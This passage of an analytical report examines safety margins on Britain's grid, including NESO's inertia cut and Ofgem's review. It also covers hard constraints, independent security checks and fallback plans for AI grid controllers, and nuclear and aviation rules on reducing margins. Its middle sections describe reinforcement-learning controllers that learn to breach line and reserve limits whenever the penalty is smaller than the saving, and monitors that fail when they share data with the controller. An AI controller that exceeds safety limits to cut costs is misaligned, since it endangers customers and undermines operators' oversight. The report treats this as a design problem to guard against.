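NESO had compared its simulations with three real disturbances. Two simulations matched the recorded frequency fairly well. The third, of the 2019 blackout, couldn't test the model because it assumed today's fast response instead of what the operator held on the day. A larger gap in the evidence was that inertia during the three events was between 172 and 276 GVA.s, so none of them tested the model near the proposed floor of 102. NESO did simulate one of the events, from December 2023, at that floor. The lowest frequency was 49.27 hertz, only 0.026 hertz lower than with the actual inertia of 172 GVA.s, but not far above the limit.

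Bell could not check the probabilities either, because NESO's data handbook did not include the outage records behind them. NESO also seemed to treat simultaneous failures at power stations as coincidences, although many are linked, as they were in 2019.

There was also little evidence that batteries could replace inertia. Bell described how batteries differ from spinning machines. A spinning machine releases energy as soon as it slows, while a battery has to detect the change and act on it. The frequency therefore always falls faster at first on a grid with less inertia, even if the batteries work perfectly. A spinning machine also has energy left to release for as long as it stays connected, down to about 47 hertz, whereas an empty battery can't help until it has recharged from the grid. Bell wanted evidence of how well the batteries had performed under many different conditions.

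The reliability of these response services depends on controllers. Grids have always relied on controllers, but modern controllers run software that owners can update after the operator has tested it. Common-mode failure is also a concern, because the units that now sell these services to NESO are all batteries and so are less varied than the machines they replace. Bell recommended that NESO obtain detailed, current models of the equipment and make sure that someone manages the updates properly. An AI controller creates the same problem if its developer retrains it after approval.

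Finally, nobody had agreed how much risk was acceptable. NESO's method weighed costs against probabilities but had no rule for what probability was low enough. Even if the 1 in 23 figure was accurate, Ofgem could not have used it alone to decide whether to approve the request.

### The refusal and the new evidence

On 12 December 2025, Ofgem declined to approve the request (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2025). It accepted NESO's general approach but found that the analysis did not show in numbers why the proposal was the right balance between cost and risk. It gave NESO until 31 March 2026 to supply validated simulations, clearer probabilities, details of its assumptions, a review of the battery market, a revised plan for the reduction and an outline of the next annual report.

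The refusal was useful because NESO knew what would change the answer. But at £96 million a year, the five and a half months until approval cost customers up to £44 million.

| What was missing | What NESO added | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Validated simulations | A consultancy rebuilt the model in different software and got the same results | A comparison with a real disturbance near 102 GVA.s |
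| Probability estimates | An explanation of how it set each rate, and where it was cautious | The rates of the largest events, which are still assumptions |
| Proof that the substitute works | A recording of one battery responding faster than required, and two days when NESO bought a third more response than usual | Delivery figures for all batteries across many events |
| Controller reliability | A description of monitoring and penalties | The risk of shared software errors, and a common standard for measuring frequency |
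| An acceptable level of risk | A comparison of several options by cost and risk | An agreed limit |

The rebuilt model is good evidence that NESO's code solves its equations correctly, but it uses the same assumptions, so it would repeat any mistake in them. Several of those assumptions are cautious. NESO assumes that every battery responds as slowly as its contract allows, and it doesn't count the extra output that newer generators and batteries must provide below 49.5 hertz if they can. This caution makes the estimates more credible for the effects the model includes, but it can't be relied on to cover effects the model leaves out, such as regional differences in frequency.

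The floor is also an estimate, because NESO cannot see all the small machines that contribute inertia. KeyFacts Energy published a critic's claim that NESO regularly misses its minimum and has real-time measurements only in Scotland. NESO says it always keeps inertia above the minimum. If true inertia were 5% below an estimate of 102, the 1,800 MW loss would make the frequency fall at 0.53 hertz a second, slightly over the limit.

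Ofgem approved the request on 28 May 2026. In December it had wanted numbers showing that the balance was right. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), it was satisfied that the new analysis "sufficiently articulates the assumptions". That is an easier test, since a clearly explained assumption can still be wrong. The approval is defensible given Bell's broad support and the slower plan, but a regulator following this procedure should hold the applicant to the original demand.

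The rules for the batteries that substitute for inertia were still changing after the approval. Providers could mark a battery as "disarmed" in their performance data and so avoid a penalty for not responding. ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026) reported in July that Ofgem had approved a penalty for doing this without an instruction from NESO, and a requirement for providers to submit operating data outside their contracted hours. It would have been better to close this gap before relying more heavily on the batteries.

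### How wrong the estimates would have to be

By NESO's figures, the cut is easy to justify. It raises the estimated risk of disconnecting customers from once in 25.89 years to once in 25.83, or about one additional event every 11,000 years. Nobody can verify such a figure, so it is more useful to ask how wrong it would have to be for the cut to cost more than it saves.

Suppose the first stage of disconnection cuts off 1,000 MW for 45 minutes. At the UK government's value of £17,000 per megawatt-hour, that costs about £13 million. Reducing the minimum inertia would have to cause more than seven extra events a year to cancel out a saving of £96 million, and the model is very unlikely to be that far off.

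If a national blackout cut off customers using 30,000 MW for 12 hours, it would cost about £6 billion at the same price, and one extra blackout in 64 years would cancel out the saving. That price may understate the harm of a long outage. If the true cost were five times higher, one extra blackout in about 320 years would cancel out the saving.

So the case depends mainly on whether automatic disconnection would stop a severe fall in frequency on a grid with little inertia. Bell identified this as a significant gap. NESO acknowledges in its supplementary report that the last full review of the disconnection scheme was in 2001. Since then, owners have connected many solar panels and wind turbines to local networks, so disconnecting an area now also removes some of the generation the grid needs. NESO plans to start a new review in 2026, which will probably continue into 2027. Ofgem could reasonably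 have delayed the last step, from 110 to 102, until it had the result. By NESO's estimate, that would have cost at most £28 million a year.

### Why experience cannot confirm the figures quickly

If events happen at random, once in *T* years on average, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*).

| Average interval between events | Chance of five years without one | Quiet years needed to rule out that rate with 95% confidence |
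|---|---|---|
| 7.3 years | 50% | 22 |
| 13 years | 68% | 39 |
| 23 years | 80% | 69 |

Five quiet years are therefore quite likely at any of these rates. A reviewer who began by thinking 1 in 7.3 and 1 in 23 equally likely should be only 61% confident in the lower risk after five quiet years. Ruling out 1 in 7.3 takes about 22 years without an event, and by then the grid will have different power stations and batteries, and probably a different minimum. The difference that matters for the inertia cut, between 1 in 7.28 and 1 in 7.24, would never show up in the record.

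This also limits what can be learned from the earlier cut. NESO reported no serious frequency events between the first reduction in February 2024 and the end of that year, and Ofgem cited operating experience since 2019 to support the approach. That experience shows that the batteries work in ordinary disturbances, but it provides almost no evidence about an event expected once in a decade or two.

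Milder events are frequent enough to test the model sooner. NESO's model predicts that the frequency will fall below 49.5 hertz 1.85 times a year under the new policy. If that is right, the chance of going two years without such a fall is only about 2.5%. A regulator could ask the operator to publish predictions for these smaller falls and compare them with the record every year. A mismatch would expose an error long before a blackout did, though a good match would not prove that the model handles the worst events, which have different causes.

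### What a ten-week trial can test

Under the approved plan, NESO lowers the floor to 110 GVA.s, observes the grid for at least ten weeks, and moves to 102 GVA.s only if the results meet its criteria. It then observes for another ten weeks. NESO chose ten weeks so that each control-room team would work two separate weeks at the lower level.

The chance of frequency falling below 49.2 hertz in ten weeks is 2.6% if the risk is 1 in 7.3 years and 0.8% if it is 1 in 23. A trial without such a fall is therefore not useful evidence for either figure, but it can supply the missing comparison between the model and a real disturbance at low inertia. The criteria require at least one event in which the frequency changes by 0.125 hertz a second or more. At 110 GVA.s, a loss of about 550 MW is enough, and losses of that size are far more common than those that threaten customers. NESO will compare the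 lowest frequency with the model's prediction. It will also check how long the frequency stays away from normal, whether it can buy enough response, and whether anything unexpected happens, such as new oscillations.

Under the plan, NESO extends the trial by five weeks or more if the results fall short. If it sees a significant risk, it returns to the previous minimum and restarts the trial only after an investigation has ruled out inertia as the cause.

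The design has weaknesses that a regulator could correct in a similar case:

- The target is only 20 half-hours of operation between the old floor and the new one. That is ten hours out of the 1,680 in ten weeks, so the trial should continue until it has collected many more.
- NESO adds the new battery response at the same time as it makes the first cut. If the frequency behaves as before, the batteries may be hiding an effect of the lower inertia. Adding the replacement first and cutting the old margin later would be safer and easier to interpret.
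- Frequency performance has to remain "consistent with normal seasonal trends", but the criterion gives no number that would count as a failure.
- NESO judges its own results. It reports them to the industry and the panel, but the plan does not include a second approval by Ofgem before the step to 102.

### The skipped review, and keeping a way back

The 2025 request took so long that it displaced the next one. The 2026 report was due by 1 April, a day after NESO's deadline for the additional evidence, and NESO needs about six months to produce a report. Ofgem's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard (“SQSS”)* (2026), a decision of 5 March, suspended the 2026 report and set 1 April 2027 as the deadline for the next. Ofgem reasoned that the suspension had no material effect on risk because the last approved policy stayed in force.

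That was true in March, when the policy in force still required 120 GVA.s. Twelve weeks later Ofgem approved the lower floor, so NESO may cut the margin in a year that has no annual review. Ofgem could have asked instead for a short report on the trial, covering the measured inertia, the response delivered and the largest falls in frequency.

NESO can return to a higher floor only if enough machines are available to provide the inertia. If lower payments lead owners to close their machines, the cut becomes permanent even if the plan allows NESO to reverse it. NESO has proposed a way to buy additional inertia at short notice, including from machines that can supply it without generating power. Pattanaik (2026), in *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving*, reported on 3 December that NESO had also agreed contracts for two batteries designed to help stabilize the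 grid and six synchronous condensers, spinning machines that provide inertia without burning fuel. With enough of this equipment, NESO could restore the margin without paying gas plants to run.

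## Setting limits on the AI controller and staying able to run without it

NESO sets a written minimum for inertia, and its control room pays for whatever is needed to keep the grid above it. When an AI controller chooses which plants run or how much reserve to hold, a minimum like this protects the grid only if the software cannot go below it to cut costs. The operator also needs a plan for when the software fails, because a grid with thinner margins is harder to run by hand.

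### Penalties and hard constraints

A developer can build a safety limit into a controller as a hard constraint, which rules out any action that would breach the limit, or as a penalty, which allows the breach but adds to the cost the controller is minimizing. If the penalty is smaller than the saving from breaching the limit, the controller will breach it.

Suppose the city with three lines needs 1,300 MW on a hot afternoon. Under the N-1 criterion, it can import at most 1,000 MW from Plant A at $30 per megawatt-hour, so Plant B supplies the other 300 MW at $50. Plant B can run as low as 200 MW, so the controller could shift as much as 100 MW from B to A, saving $20 an hour for each megawatt.

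| Penalty per MW over the limit | Plant B's cost per MWh | Imports chosen | Hourly saving | Hourly penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $50 | 1,100 MW | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| $25 | $50 | 1,000 MW | None | None |
| $25 | $90 | 1,100 MW | $6,000 | $2,500 |

With imports of 1,100 MW, the loss of one line would leave the other two 10% above their ratings. The last row is the most worrying, because a $25 penalty could prevent breaches for months and then fail when power near the city became expensive, which is often when the grid is under strain. The penalty has to exceed the largest saving a breach could bring.

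Training can weaken a penalty further. Many experimental controllers use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns to repeat those that score well. Suppose exceeding the import limit saves $2,000 an hour and a line fails once in 5,000 hours, so the controller saves $10 million between failures. If each failure would cause a blackout that costs customers $20 million, but the developers set the penalty at $5 million, the controller will learn to exceed the limit.

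*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) gives the usual reason for accepting this danger. Strict limits on voltage and line loading left the learner too little room to explore, so the researchers replaced them with a weighted safety term. The weight determines how much overload the controller will accept for a given saving.

Sometimes, however, no action satisfies all the hard constraints. If Plant B breaks down, no schedule can deliver 1,300 MW within a 1,000 MW import limit, and the software returns no answer. Real dispatch programs therefore enforce many limits with steep penalties instead. PJM (2023) gave a default penalty of $30,000 per megawatt-hour for its own lines in the day-ahead market. In June 2025, PJM set the penalty at $2,000 for some named equipment because the software had trouble reaching valid solutions. ERCOT's *Methodology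 for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2024) similarly caps the cost the Texas software can incur to resolve a breach.

These penalties apply often enough to affect bills. They made up $3.01 of PJM's average real-time price of $33.74 per megawatt-hour in 2024, up from $1.62 the year before, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2024 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2025). A penalty can apply even when a line isn't overloaded, because PJM may aim for a flow below the line's actual limit. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, prices reserves in a similar way, using the demand curves described in its *TAC Report* (2025).

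The minimums in the margin register should be hard constraints on the AI controller that its developers can't change. If the constraints rule out every action, the controller should hand the decision to staff or to a conventional program with published penalties. The program then records which limit it relaxed. A regulator can count these events, and a rising count is an early sign that a margin is too thin.

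### Testing each action before it takes effect

A hard constraint inside a learned model still depends on the model's prediction of what an action will do. An independent security check is a separate program that tests the action first:

1. The controller proposes a change, such as switching off Plant B.
2. The check takes current measurements and calculates the flows and voltages that would follow.
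3. It repeats the calculation for every event on the contingency list, such as the loss of each line.
4. It confirms that reserve, inertia and voltage control would stay above the minimums in the register.
5. If everything passes, the change takes effect. If not, the check blocks it and applies a substitute that engineers have approved in advance.

The fourth step is necessary because a controller that trims the reserve by 0.15% a day could pass every test of line flows.

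The action that replaces a blocked one needs as much thought as the safety check that blocks it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) simulated a 14-node grid with a line forced out of service. A safety check blocked any action it predicted would load a line above 98% of its limit, and the controller did nothing instead. The check extended the average run from 50 steps to 158 out of a possible 200. But the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit on average, probably because doing nothing after an outage can be unsafe. A two-level controller with the same kind of check lasted all 200 steps, with a peak line loading of 85%.

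This is weak evidence, because the paper is inconsistent about its methods and each result averages only 20 runs. On a larger grid, the controller survived all 200 steps even without the check. The check also predicted outcomes with the same simulator that stood in for the grid, an advantage no real check has.

A real check can fail along with the controller if they share data. Suppose a controller proposes an action every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, and one in 1,000 is unsafe. A check that misses 1% of these 105 unsafe actions lets about one a year through. But suppose a fifth of them result from bad data, such as a database that lists a disconnected line as working. If the check reads the same database, it misses all 21 of those, and about 22 unsafe actions a year take effect.

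A check that learned from the same records as the controller has a similar weakness, because both are likely to make mistakes in the same unusual conditions. Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, trained a model on a 118-node grid with every line in service, then used it to estimate the grid's state after the loss of any single line. The estimates were accurate, and such a tool could help an operator study more cases. But the mathematical guarantee is only that the calculation settles on an answer, which could still be wrong. It would be safer to use the learned model to find the most worrying cases and a conventional physics calculation to approve the action.

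Making the safety check fully independent of the AI controller is expensive, because few control rooms have two complete sets of measurements. An operator can still buy the check from a different developer, withhold its contingency list from the controller's developers, and compare the most important measurements with a second source. The operator can also submit actions it knows are unsafe and count how many the check misses.

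### Experiments that count breaches as well as cost

A learned model can produce low-cost schedules that are almost always insecure. *Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) tested this on a 300-node grid in November. Each schedule had to respect every limit with all lines working and after the loss of any one of 32 lines. Two existing kinds of learned model met this requirement in only 1.4% and 15.7% of the 2,000 test cases. The test was strict, and an overload of just over 0.001 MW counted as a failure, but the worst overload after an outage averaged 18.4 and 12.7 MW, respectively. A repair step made all the schedules secure, but they cost at least 0.39% more than the optimum.

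Their own model, Loop-OPF, repeats the steps of a conventional solver and learns only how large each step should be. It was secure in every case, at almost exactly the lowest possible cost, but its mathematical guarantee holds only if the calculation runs until it converges. In a separate test with a limited number of steps and outages missing from the training data, its worst overloads averaged up to 1.6% of a line's rating. Two rival models averaged between 2.5% and 17.6% on the three congested grids.

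Of the 411 branches, the security test covered the 32 lines with the largest flows, excluding any whose loss would split the grid. The example of three unequal lines showed that losing a lightly loaded line can be the worst case, so passing this test does not guarantee that the grid meets N-1.

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, combined a machine-learning dispatch model with a conventional solver as a fallback. The model predicts a schedule and a lower bound on the cost of any possible schedule. If the predicted schedule costs $101,000 an hour and the bound is $100,000, the schedule costs at most 1% more than the optimum. When the gap between the two exceeds the user's tolerance, the solver computes the schedule instead. On a 9,241-node grid with a 1% tolerance, the combination solved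 240,000 cases in under a second, compared with about 12 minutes for the solver alone.

The fallback is needed because models with an average error below 1% can have worst-case errors above 100%, as Klamkin and colleagues point out. But the certificate covers only cost. Their dispatch problem lets lines overload for a penalty and includes no contingencies, so a certified schedule may still be insecure.

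Operating a grid continuously is harder than producing a single schedule. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), developed with French, British and German grid operators, is a set of tests in which a controller must keep a simulated grid running for a month. The table shows how much of the month the best controller kept the grid running on the easiest version of four tests. The hand-written rules let the controller act only when a line exceeds 95% of its capacity, and some also restore the original layout afterward.

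| Test grid | Learned controller alone | With hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nodes, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 nodes, maintenance and surprise outages | 6% | 29% |
| 118 nodes, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 nodes, maintenance, surprise outages and batteries | 7% | 28% |

On the 14-node grid, controllers trained to obey explicit limits overloaded lines more severely than those trained without them. The researchers suspect that the limits made the task too hard to learn. Successful controllers tended to keep more unused capacity on the lines, which the scoring rewarded. Training was limited to 48 hours, so these scores are not the best the methods could achieve. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested an approach based on the game-playing program AlphaZero and also concluded that reinforcement learning alone was not enough. Their approach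 worked best with some hand-written rules and a simple reward for keeping the grid running.

None of these tests closely reproduces a real grid. Marchesini and colleagues note that real systems can have thousands of nodes, that their data are synthetic, and that testing random outages doesn't replace checking every N-1 event. The two dispatch experiments reached a realistic size, but only by using a simplified network model that leaves out voltage, so neither could have detected a problem like the one in Iberia. The results are a strong reason to require an independent check, but they can't be used to predict how often a particular commercial controller would breach its limits.

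### The controller as a contingency

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA, published voluntary advice on AI in industrial control systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They recommend that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators set performance thresholds for switching back. Emergency plans should cover the ways the AI can fail and how to bypass it. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

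The advice covers every industry, so it doesn't specify how much reserve a grid operator should hold against an AI failure. The operator can work that out by adding the controller to its contingency list and estimating what the grid would lose if the controller failed.

Suppose one controller directs 30 batteries that are supplying 600 MW. If the batteries stop when the controller's commands stop, the grid loses 600 MW at once. If a faulty command switches them from full output to full charging, the change is 1,200 MW, more than the largest loss Britain was required to cover in 2019. The operator must hold reserve for that event or make it smaller. It could, for example, limit how many batteries one controller directs, or program each battery to continue at its last safe setting and reject sudden reversals.

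A controller that returns stale values is harder to notice than one that stops, because this morning's reserve figure looks just as plausible this afternoon. Every result therefore needs a time stamp, and a separate program should raise an alarm when the results get too old. Staff may also withdraw a tool during a storm because they no longer trust its output, so an operator can't assume the tool will be unavailable only on quiet days.

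### A 300 MW cut that depends on the tool

Suppose a fixed table requires 2,000 MW of reserve, and an AI tool allows 1,700 MW on most days, a saving similar to the one NESO announced. At $5 per megawatt per hour, holding 300 MW less saves $13.1 million a year. But if the tool fails, the operator can no longer assume that 1,700 MW is enough, and it needs the 300 MW back quickly.

Owners will charge for keeping that capacity on call, which comes to $2.6 million a year at $1 per megawatt an hour. If the tool is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, using the capacity at short notice adds another $1.3 million at $50 per megawatt an hour. After both costs, the saving is about $9.2 million, or 70% of the original claim.

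Returning to the old table is not always safe, because during a storm a tool that responds to the weather may set a higher reserve than the table does.

| | Calm day | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Working AI tool | 1,700 MW | 2,600 MW |
| Tool stuck on a calm morning's value | 1,700 MW | 1,700 MW |

If the tool stops during the storm and the operator reverts to the table, the fallback itself cuts the reserve by 600 MW. If the tool is stuck, the grid is 900 MW short and the screen shows nothing wrong. A rule for restoring the reserve has to cover both cases:

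- The tool counts as unavailable when its latest result is more than 30 minutes old, when an essential input is missing, or when staff withdraw it.
- The requirement immediately becomes the table's figure or the tool's last valid recommendation, whichever is higher. If a storm is forecast or under way, it is at least 2,600 MW.
- Batteries supply the first 100 MW within 10 minutes, and hydro or gas plants supply the other 200 MW within 30. The operator arranges the additional storm reserve when the forecast is issued.
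- If the reserve is still short after 30 minutes, staff reduce exports or buy emergency power.
- The lower reserve returns only after engineers have found the fault and the tool has run for 24 hours without controlling anything.

If the 88 hours are spread over 20 separate failures, the rule reduces the time spent short of reserve from 88 hours a year to at most 10. The capacity on call must be able to start without the tool or its communications link, and no other team may count it as backup for a different cut.

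### Operator skill and response time

The city's lines could carry 1,200 MW instead of 1,000 MW if staff could always reduce the flow within 20 minutes of a line failure. Suppose they take eight minutes with an AI tool and 25 without it. The extra 200 MW is then safe only while the tool works. If the tool fails, staff have to reduce imports to 1,000 MW immediately, even if every line is still working.

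CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A response time measured before the tool was introduced may therefore be out of date two years later. Experience at the old margins is also poor preparation for thinner ones, which leave less time to correct a mistake. Operators should hold regular drills without the tool, at the margins they propose to use, and record the slowest crew's time in the register. If that crew can't keep up, operators have to widen the margin whenever the tool is unavailable.

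Human approval also needs testing before it counts as protection. ERCOT expects machine learning to help its operators decide faster at critical moments, when they have the least time to question its advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) sets out a way to measure experts' trust and workload when they use an AI assistant for contingency analysis. A grid operator could also insert 20 dangerous recommendations into a simulator exercise. If staff reject only six, the grid operator should assume in its safety case that human approval stops no more than 30% of such errors.

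The columnist Dej Knuckey writes in *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* (2026) that the efficiency argument for AI fails if a person has to verify every output. That is a good reason to have an independent program do the routine checking, so that people can focus on the cases it blocks or can't assess.

A second control room does not solve the problem if it runs the same software. Kroposki proposes a backup center that can be operational within hours (*Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies). Until it is running, the crew in the main room must rely on the reserve already available.

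### Faults that develop too fast for people

Manual control can be too slow in an emergency. In Spain, the grid collapsed before staff could switch on the remaining reactors. Kroposki argues that operators need help most in an emergency, when they may face, for example, 1,000 alarms an hour. Requiring a person to approve every action would make such emergencies more dangerous.

However, fixed rules can also provide a fast response. Relays and frequency-response batteries already follow such rules, which engineers can test in advance. An AI controller is more useful in the minutes and hours before a fast response is needed, when it can predict a shortage of voltage control and start a plant before the shortage occurs.

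An operator can therefore leave the first seconds of a disturbance to fixed automatic equipment and let the AI add protection without waiting for approval. Any action that reduces a margin should have to pass the independent check and, if time allows, a person's review. Added protection also needs limits, because it can do harm at the wrong moment. Switching on more shunt reactors during the oscillations in Spain would have further reduced voltages that were already low. A local voltage measurement should be able to override the AI and block that command.

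## How nuclear, aviation and dam regulators control cuts to margins

An independent check can keep a controller from going below its minimum margins, but someone still has to decide when those minimums may be lowered. Regulators of nuclear plants, airlines and dams already have working procedures for judging operators' claims that better analysis justifies smaller margins.

### Changes a US nuclear plant can make without asking

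Every US nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, procedures and calculations behind its license. The owner may change any of these without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change alters the license's technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. The rule is known as 10 CFR 50.59, and its text is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. The owner has to apply for a license amendment if the change would:

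- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident already analyzed (two criteria)
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction of important equipment (two criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
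- depart from the method of calculation used in the safety analysis.

The last criterion is the most useful for judging AI. Suppose an analysis calculates a peak fuel temperature of 1,150°C in an accident, against a limit of 1,200°C, and a newer program calculates 1,050°C. The apparent margin has tripled although nothing in the plant has changed, and the owner could use the extra 100 degrees to run the reactor harder. Under the rule, the owner may adjust the existing method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for that use. NRC staff explained in 1997 that comparing the results of two methods is not a valid test of a change. The owner has to run the same valid method on the plant before and after the change.

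The owner judges whether a change passes, writes down the reasons, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The rule also covers the staff response times assumed in the analysis, so an owner can't start relying on a faster crew without documenting why the change passes.

The rule is weaker against gradual change, because the baseline for each new change includes the earlier ones. If 5% counted as a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction, ten successive changes could raise it by 63% without any needing approval.

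### Numerical limits on added risk

For changes that do need approval, an owner can support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the estimated frequencies of the accidents that analysts have identified. Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how the NRC judges such requests. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of severe fuel-damage accidents per reactor per year.

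| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without a calculation of the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. The boundaries are deliberately approximate, and regulators review a result more intensively the closer it is to a boundary.

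Even if the estimated increase in risk is small, the NRC approves the change only if it also complies with existing regulations (unless the owner requests an exemption), leaves sufficient safety margins, preserves defense in depth, and comes with a plan for monitoring its effects. Defense in depth means successive layers of protection, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them. The NRC values it partly because it covers failures that nobody has thought to include in the risk model. The agency could have let owners remove everything not needed for adequate protection, but it chose a more restrictive policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

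The guide also covers cuts that add up. Suppose an owner makes twelve requests, each adding 0.9 in a million to the yearly risk. Each is below the lowest threshold, but together they add 10.8 in a million, an increase the NRC would not normally consider in a single request. The NRC therefore expects owners to report the effect of earlier changes that the risk model doesn't yet include. When a request combines several changes and any of them raises risk, the owner should calculate the effect of each one and should not offset more risk from likely events with less risk from unlikely ones. A regulator could have applied both rules to the British request that combined less inertia with more batteries.

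After approval, the owner tracks whether the equipment performs as the analysis assumed, and makes corrections if it doesn't. The owner keeps the results on site for inspectors but does not have to send them to the NRC. Withdrawing an approval is harder than granting it. The NRC can order changes to a license, but it normally has to justify the cost of imposing a stricter requirement on an existing plant, unless adequate protection is at stake.

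The best-known failure came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, owned by FirstEnergy, the utility whose grid set off the 2003 blackout. In late 2001 the NRC wanted plants whose reactor lids were at risk of cracking to inspect them by the end of the year. After a risk assessment that drew on the guide, it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded in 2004 that the risk estimate was flawed. The analysis had concentrated on cracks and did not cover a hole like this.

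### The changes proposed in 2026

The 2018 guide was still the latest version on the NRC's list in April 2026, but the agency has proposed using similar calculations to loosen 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published in July, would let owners use a risk assessment to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions is minimal. Owners could also adopt new calculation methods without case-by-case approval if the NRC had approved their program for testing such methods. The program would have to show that the software solves its equations correctly, compare its results with real data, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

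There is a reasonable case for the second change. Old methods can be less accurate than new ones, and a rule that makes every improvement expensive discourages owners from adopting better ones. The NRC's advisory committee foresaw this problem in a 1999 letter, warning that the method criterion could become a "zero increase" constraint.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the new proposal in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It supported the proposal overall but found little guidance on how owners should judge whether margins and defense in depth remain adequate. NRC staff now check those judgments when they review a request, but under the new rule owners would make them alone. The committee recommended that early audits focus on these judgments. It also doubted that new reactor designs, which have little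 operating data, could easily use the testing program, although the NRC expects these designs in particular to benefit.

According to the committee's letter, each change would have to add less than 0.5 in a million to the yearly core damage frequency, and the plant's total would have to stay below 100 in a million. A plant that starts at 20 in a million could make about 160 such changes before it reached the cap, and its estimated risk would then be five times its starting level. The other criteria would probably stop many of these changes, but a cap on the total still lets the safest plants add the most risk. A limit on the cumulative increase since licensing would prevent this.

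Public comments on the proposal were due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule had become the first major reactor change completed under the same executive order. Some newer plants can already use another route, an industry method for evaluating changes by risk, which the NRC endorsed in June in Regulatory Guide 1.261 (Federal Register, 2026).

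### Contingency fuel on European airlines

A jet airliner carries fuel for the planned trip, contingency fuel for unexpected winds and delays, a final reserve for 30 minutes of flying and, usually, enough extra fuel to reach an alternate airport. Pilots plan never to use the final reserve. If they calculate that they will land at the nearest suitable airport with less than that reserve, they must declare an emergency.

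Since October 2022, European Union rules have allowed airlines to use one of three fuel schemes. Under the basic scheme, contingency fuel is 5% of the trip fuel or enough for five minutes of holding, whichever is greater. Under the second, airlines that meet extra conditions can use set variations, including a statistical method based on the fuel used on earlier flights. The third is an individual scheme, which an airline designs itself.

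Under the statistical method, an airline compares planned and actual fuel use for each combination of route and aircraft type over a rolling two-year period. It then carries enough extra fuel to cover a chosen share of the differences. European guidance has given 99% as an example for flights of more than two hours with a suitable airport along the way. The airline adds 3% of the trip fuel if there is no such airport. Covering 90% may be enough if there is one and the destination has good weather and runways.

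Suppose two four-hour flights each need 20,000 kg of trip fuel, and both have a suitable airport along the way. One flies a quiet route, where flights burn an average of 100 kg more than planned, with a standard deviation of 250 kg. The other flies to a congested airport, on a route where the average is 200 kg and the standard deviation is 500 kg. If these differences are normally distributed, extra fuel equal to the average plus 2.33 standard deviations would cover the excess burn on 99% of flights.

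| Contingency fuel | Quiet route | Busy route | Total for both | Overruns in 1,000 flights on each route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of trip fuel | 1,000 kg | 1,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 55 |
| 99% coverage | 682 kg | 1,363 kg | 2,045 kg | 20 |
| Whichever is lower on each route | 682 kg | 1,000 kg | 1,682 kg | 65 |

The statistical method requires about the same fuel in total but cuts overruns by almost two-thirds, because it moves fuel to the route that needs it. An airline that used it only where it saved fuel would carry 16% less fuel than under the percentage rule and have more overruns, so a regulator should ask which routes use each method. The method allows less fuel only when the crew has somewhere else to land. Without an airport along the way, the quiet route would need 1,282 kg, more than the 5% rule requires.

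The saving is also smaller than the amount of fuel removed, because unused fuel stays in the tank for the next flight. If carrying extra weight burns about 3% of that weight in fuel each hour, loading 318 kg less fuel on the quiet flight saves only about 38 kg.

To use an individual scheme, the airline must measure the safety of its current scheme, show that it can support flights from the ground, and provide a risk assessment showing that the new scheme is equally safe. After approval, the airline monitors indicators such as how often flights use all their contingency fuel, divert, or land with less than the final reserve. The national authority must reassess the scheme periodically and can amend or revoke it. The airline can then go back to the basic scheme on its next flight by loading more fuel.

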